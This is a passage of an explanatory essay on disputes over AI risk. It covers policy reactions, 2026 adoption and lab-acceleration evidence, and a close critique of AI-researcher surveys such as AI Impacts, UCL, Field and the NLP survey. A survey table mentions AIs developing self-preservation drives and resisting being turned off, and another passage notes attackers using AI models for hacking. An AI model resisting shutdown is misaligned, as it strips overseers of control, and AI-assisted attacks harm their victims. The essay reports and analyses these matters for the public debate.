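Two days after the release, David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning the warnings of catastrophe. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that the warnings assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the best models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He also thought people still had to set the models' objectives and check their work. According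 to Fortune (2025), he concluded that AI's effect on the economy was fine as well.

Close competition between models was fair evidence that no company had yet begun to pull ahead through self-improvement. But *AI 2027* had set that event in 2027, so events in August 2025 could not refute that forecast. Many warnings also never involved a single dominant model. Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, for example, had warned senators about biological weapons, a danger that grows if several companies have equally capable models. Sacks himself allowed that the situation "could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported.

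Narayanan and Kapoor called the new interest in their essay "strange". They had predicted that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if it improved quickly, not that it would stop improving. They thought neither a disappointing product nor a breakthrough should change whether people agreed with them. They also thought people had misjudged GPT-5. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day, and GPT-5 brought them to many more people by switching to them automatically. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, likewise judged that OpenAI had aimed the product at everyday users.

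Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would adopt the story of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. Sacks held power himself, so in his case a deflationary argument did reach someone with power, but too late to have caused the administration's policy. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025, and in July the White House had published a plan to remove regulations and speed up development. Sacks's post defended a course Trump had already chosen, which competition with China and the wishes of technology companies explain well enough.

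Sacks made the same case in January 2026, warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). By September the mood had reversed. Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligence'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the discussion of AI. The complaint followed a security incident at Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within the decade. In December the White House, which had declared the warnings wrong, announced precautions against AI's dangers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

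### The predictions in 2026

American business has mostly behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures, and that use was rising gradually. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published that November, Gallup reported that 16 percent of employees used AI daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. Thompson, who was otherwise critical of the essay, found that growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, thought people were adopting the technology "in the most normal way imaginable".

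The gap between test scores and useful work has persisted too. In November the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that it had given six recent models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks. The models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, though the best ones reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

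Inside the laboratories, events have been closer to what the AI Futures Project predicted. Anthropic told investors in October that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The company also estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Neither number measures progress directly, since engineers can produce a lot of code without producing better models.

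METR sought a more direct measure in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgment that the field was nowhere near self-improvement now looks doubtful.

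AI can progress rapidly in laboratories while ordinary companies adopt it slowly, so each camp can cite evidence for its view. Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously, but argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a reasonable answer about jobs, but it does not address dangers that can come directly from a laboratory or an attacker.

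By the fall of 2026, cyberattacks had begun to provide some evidence about nonproliferation and resilience. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks since September. Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about nonproliferation, as does the agency's judgment that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. But many organizations had not adopted that practice. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble*. Resilience requires defenses to spread through hospitals, schools and small companies,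 and Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of electricity suggests that this will be slow.

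## What surveys of AI researchers show

The engineers in these disputes are famous partly because they disagree with other famous people, so their statements do not show how many colleagues share their views. Surveys of AI researchers can give a rough estimate. Several teams have run them since 2016, and the two largest seem to contradict each other. In one, half of the researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, at 5 percent or more. In the other, about 3 percent named that kind of catastrophe as their greatest worry about AI.

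### Tools and agents

The most direct evidence on whether deflationary views go with lower concern comes from a much smaller survey, reported in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. The 111 respondents had graduate training or at least a year's work in machine learning. They rated nine statements, drawn from earlier interviews with AI experts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

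| Statement | Agreed | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
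| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

In Field's sample, people who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that someone can always switch a system off. Field calls this set of beliefs "AI as controllable tool". The opposite set, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the expectation that AIs will have self-preservation drives with the view that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

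The link was loose, however. The clusters were of statements rather than people, and most answers on whether AIs will be tools lay near the middle of the scale. Many respondents also held views from both sets. Catastrophic risks were overstated in the view of 43 percent, while 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Someone can believe that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

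Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. In the survey, 21 percent of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. At least 37 percent, and probably more, had therefore heard of the idea, though the abstract mistakenly gives the figure as 21 percent. The abstract also gives 78 percent for the share who wanted researchers to be concerned, where the table has 77.

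The evidence that unfamiliarity causes skepticism is weak. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent (only three or four people) thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

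Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped to settle this. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect. A few minutes of reading also teaches people much less than studying the field would.

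The differences between professions are especially uncertain. Apparently only seven safety researchers and 14 people from industry rated these statements, since the two groups' averages are all whole numbers divided by seven and by 14 (1.57, for example, is 11 ÷ 7). Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey. Even for the whole sample, a figure such as 37 percent could be off by about nine points in either direction by chance alone, and nobody knows how the 90 percent who did not reply would have answered.

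### Understanding and catastrophe

Doubting that language models understand anything is different from doubting that they will have goals, and people who doubt that models understand may be no less concerned about AI risk. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It reported the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who had.

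Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Emily Bender's position that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone was therefore close to a majority view among her colleagues. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

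Women's answers to the two questions did not follow the pattern Field's clusters would suggest. Only 37 percent of women thought text-only models could understand language, compared with 58 percent of men, but 46 percent of women thought a nuclear-level catastrophe was plausible, well above the overall figure. Members of underrepresented minorities were also more worried, and Michael and colleagues suggest that both groups had seen technology harm people like them. These are group percentages, so they do not show that the same women gave both answers. They do fit the "stochastic parrots" paper's argument that models are dangerous because they lack understanding.

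Some respondents objected to the question about catastrophe because they thought nobody should describe AI as making decisions when people choose its data, design and uses. Arthur Samuel made the same argument in his 1960 reply to Wiener. Others thought "all-out nuclear war" was too extreme and would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues concluded that the 36 percent agreement figure understates serious concern about AI's harms. That conclusion is reasonable for harms in general, but the objections do not show that more people expected a catastrophe of that size.

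The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers. Their average guess on understanding, 49 percent, was almost exactly right. They did much worse on scaling, the practice of improving models by adding data and computing power. They guessed that 47 percent of the field would agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 percent agreed. This was the largest error in the survey. People who were completely confident in their guesses made slightly larger errors than those who were only slightly confident.

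Doubts about scaling were not reliable either. Half of the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar and meaning based on linguistic theory, but language models have since mastered most of the field's standard tasks without such representations.

### Five percent, three times

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll asked only when superintelligence would arrive. The same year, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began a series of surveys that ask researchers both when they expect advanced AI and what they think it will do. It surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the main results of the latest published round.

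| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Even odds that machines can do every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026. The published surveys therefore predate most of the progress that has changed the debate.

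The median is the middle answer, so half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more. It stayed the same for seven years, although the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, fell from 14 percent to 9 percent between those two surveys. In 2016, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing human extinction. By 2023 the share had risen to 70 percent.

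The 2023 survey came closest to measuring deflationary attitudes when it asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 respondents, 55 percent said almost entirely or to a large extent, and 16 percent said not much or hardly at all. Another group read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced system may deliver what people ask for instead of what they want, which is the problem that people who fear loss of control usually have in mind. In that group, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than other AI research.

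### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, at random.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

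Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave the higher estimate. The words "inability to control" probably made a particular scenario easier to imagine. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves.

The doubling of the median overstates the change in responses. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a few more people choose 10. Across the three versions, the share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 41 to 51 percent, and the median becomes 10 once that share passes half.

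Wording had a much larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, respondents' forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have reminded people of the difficulties. The form of the question also affected the dates. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent put human-level AI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

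The largest effect comes from a separate study that Grace and colleagues describe, in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. People who write "5 percent" may therefore only mean "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This makes it unlikely that most answers of 5 percent stand for one in a million, but it does not show that a researcher could defend 5 percent against 1 percent.

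Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' figure. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had progressed rapidly in the two years since the researchers were surveyed, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also plainly not typical.

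### One worry each

The University College London (UCL) team set out to avoid such numbers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports their survey of 4,260 authors of AI papers in 92 countries, conducted in June and July 2024. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three.

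| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| The public's misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Some researchers expressed deflationary views as worries about how people understand AI. One was most troubled that people do not see AI as merely "a fancy description of various statistical methods", and another wanted people to know roughly how AI works, as they do with a washing machine. Hype and public misunderstanding together drew more mentions than existential risk and alignment together. A further 1.4 percent had no worries, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

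Respondents' worries varied with what they expected of the technology. About half (51 percent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed, though the survey left each person to decide what AGI means. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry of 5 percent of the believers and 1 percent of the nonbelievers, whereas hype was the greatest worry of 2 percent of the believers and 10 percent of the nonbelievers. Field likewise found that expectations about what AI will become are associated with concern. But the great majority of those who thought AGI inevitable named some other worry, which shows that believing in AGI is very different from fearing it.

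### Why both results can be true

If 1,000 researchers answered as both surveys suggest, about 500 would put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 percent or more. When asked for their single greatest worry, 34 of the 1,000 would name existential risk and 40 would name alignment or control. At least 426 of the 500 would therefore worry more about something else. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance still thinks it probably won't happen, while fake videos and job losses are already happening.

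The AI Impacts survey alone produced both results. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers in the two surveys therefore ranked their worries in much the same way, and the surveys differed mostly in what they asked.

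The surveys also agree more than the categories suggest. The AI Impacts question covers extinction by any route, including deliberate use of AI to make a weapon. A UCL respondent with that fear might have written about malicious use, the most common worry. Karanam, the UCL researcher who sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case. She also says the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

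A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, more than almost any other harm on the UCL list could cause. Researchers who took their own estimate literally and weighed harms this way would mostly have named extinction. Either researchers discount dangers that seem distant and vague, as most people do, or many of them do not fully believe the number they wrote down. The UCL result is therefore some evidence that the 5 percent is a loose guess, but not that researchers think the chance is zero.

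### What each side says about the other's method

O'Donovan and colleagues complain that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and range of opinion among scientists and leaves no room for people to describe risk in other ways. They also point out that AI Impacts, which runs the survey, is concerned with existential risk. Their complaint is fair for the extinction questions but not for the whole survey, which also covered misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control.

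In its reply, AI Impacts focuses on who answered, comparing its own 15 percent response rate with 4 percent for the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, report 7.6 percent. The two UCL figures differ because they count different groups. Of 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6 percent) started the survey, 5,318 (5.3 percent) finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses (4.3 percent). AI Impacts counts everyone who answered any question, and about 14 percent of the people it reached got to the last one. Its response rate was higher by any of these measures, probably because it offered each respondent $50 and sent several reminders, while the UCL team paid nothing.

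AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team did not try to measure how respondents differed from people who ignored the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. The two surveys also invited different groups. UCL included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, while AI Impacts invited authors from six leading venues.

Several outside researchers have criticized the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the researchers' association AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to do every task will exist. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful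 risk analysis".

His point about the assumption applies to the question on the overall effect of such machines, but not to the three questions about extinction, which mention only future or advanced AI and had medians at least as high. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, and AI Impacts mostly concedes it, describing the answers as rough estimates that justify more thorough investigation. But it argues that the answers still refute the common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

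Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she does most emails from strangers. She told Scientific American that the sample probably favored junior people and those eager to be heard, and that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how AI would cause it. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat.

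The nonrespondents are a serious gap. Only about 8 percent of the people who received the 2023 survey are known to have given an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If everyone else had thought the risk negligible, the median would be far lower. AI Impacts has reasonable evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. People who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result did not depend on people already worried about AI. Indifferent people may still have skipped the survey, but they would have done so before seeing the questions.

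### Scaling and dates

Researchers doubt the current route to AGI more than they doubt that AGI is possible. In an AAAI panel's survey of 475 of the association's members, published in 2025 and summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AGI could still arrive soon through a new method. In the same survey, 77 percent said they would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

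Progress since then has not settled the question. The models of 2026 are larger than those of 2024, but much of their ability also comes from training that rewards them for solving problems step by step. Skeptics can call this training the new ingredient they said was missing, while their opponents can call it an extension of current approaches.

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports when they expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption, the dates could only be later, since some people think it may take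 longer.

The institute's median expert nevertheless expects AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electricity. The review warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, and that differently worded questions produce substantially different results.

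In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Clay Mathematics Institute prize problem, and 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals. Three years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge guiding the approach.

Grace and colleagues also asked which occupation would be among the last machines could take over. The most common kind of answer was computing and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, ahead of science and medicine. By September 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The survey asked about whole occupations, and writing code is only part of these jobs, but researchers seem to have been especially slow to expect progress in the work they knew best. That error is a reason for caution when engineers say a machine can't do something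 because they know how hard it is.

### Laboratories and universities

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly denied that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Staff at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles. These findings suggest the opposite of what O'Donovan and colleagues expected, which was that the people closest to AI would be the least certain about it, as sociologists have found with other technologies.

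The interviewees suggested reasons why academics make deflationary statements about AI. A professor described skepticism as part of university culture, where people who do not criticize seem not to know enough. A doctoral student said a colleague who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers at the laboratories said their leaders encouraged such discussions, and one said colleagues had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. These accounts support David Krueger's argument that the field's history of failed promises still makes academics wary, though he helped to write the study.

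Skeptics among the interviewees offered another explanation, that laboratories depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Laboratories also attract people who already believe in AGI. The interviews cannot show which explanation matters more. The figure of 20 out of 25 also cannot be generalized to all researchers, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through a program that trains AI safety researchers.

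The UCL survey found less of a divide. Karanam reports that existential risk worried academics and industry researchers about equally. Industry researchers were slightly more likely to name hype as their greatest worry, at 7 percent compared with 4 percent of academics. Most people in industry do not work at the few laboratories building the most advanced models, which may explain the difference.

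### How people have cited the results

Campaigners have preferred to cite the highest figures. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari, with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, asked readers of The New York Times to imagine boarding an airplane when half of its engineers thought there was a 10 percent chance of a crash. They were citing the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which they described as covering more than 700 researchers. The 10 percent figure was the median answer to the question about losing control, which only 162 of the researchers had answered. Those 162 were a random subset, so the extrapolation was legitimate, but the essay left out the 5 percent median among another 149 who had answered the broader question.

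The airplane comparison also assumes that researchers understand AI's dangers as well as engineers understand an airplane's. Aircraft engineers can base their risk estimates on tests and crash records, but nobody has such records for advanced AI.

Journalists often dropped the qualifications. In January 2024, as Scientific American described, headlines said researchers saw a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. VentureBeat's headline gave the forecast of even odds that AI beats people at all tasks within about 20 years, but not the much later date for all occupations. In a TIME profile of Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research",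 although only 70 percent wanted it to have more priority.

Articles have also overstated skeptical results. Scientific American's headline states that the survey exaggerates the risks, but the text reports only that some researchers fear it was biased. After the AAAI panel published its results, the website Futurism reported that most AI researchers thought the industry was pouring billions into a dead end. The panel members had said that scaling would probably not produce AGI, which is a different question from whether the investment would pay off. Karanam's article answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not", but the UCL team asked only whether existential risk was respondents' greatest worry, not whether it concerned them.

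The NLP survey's finding reached its widest audience through Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that many officials read. The April 2023 edition included the 36 percent figure, and news outlets soon reported that a third of researchers feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The respondents had called such a catastrophe plausible, not likely, and had answered almost a year earlier, before most of them could have used ChatGPT.
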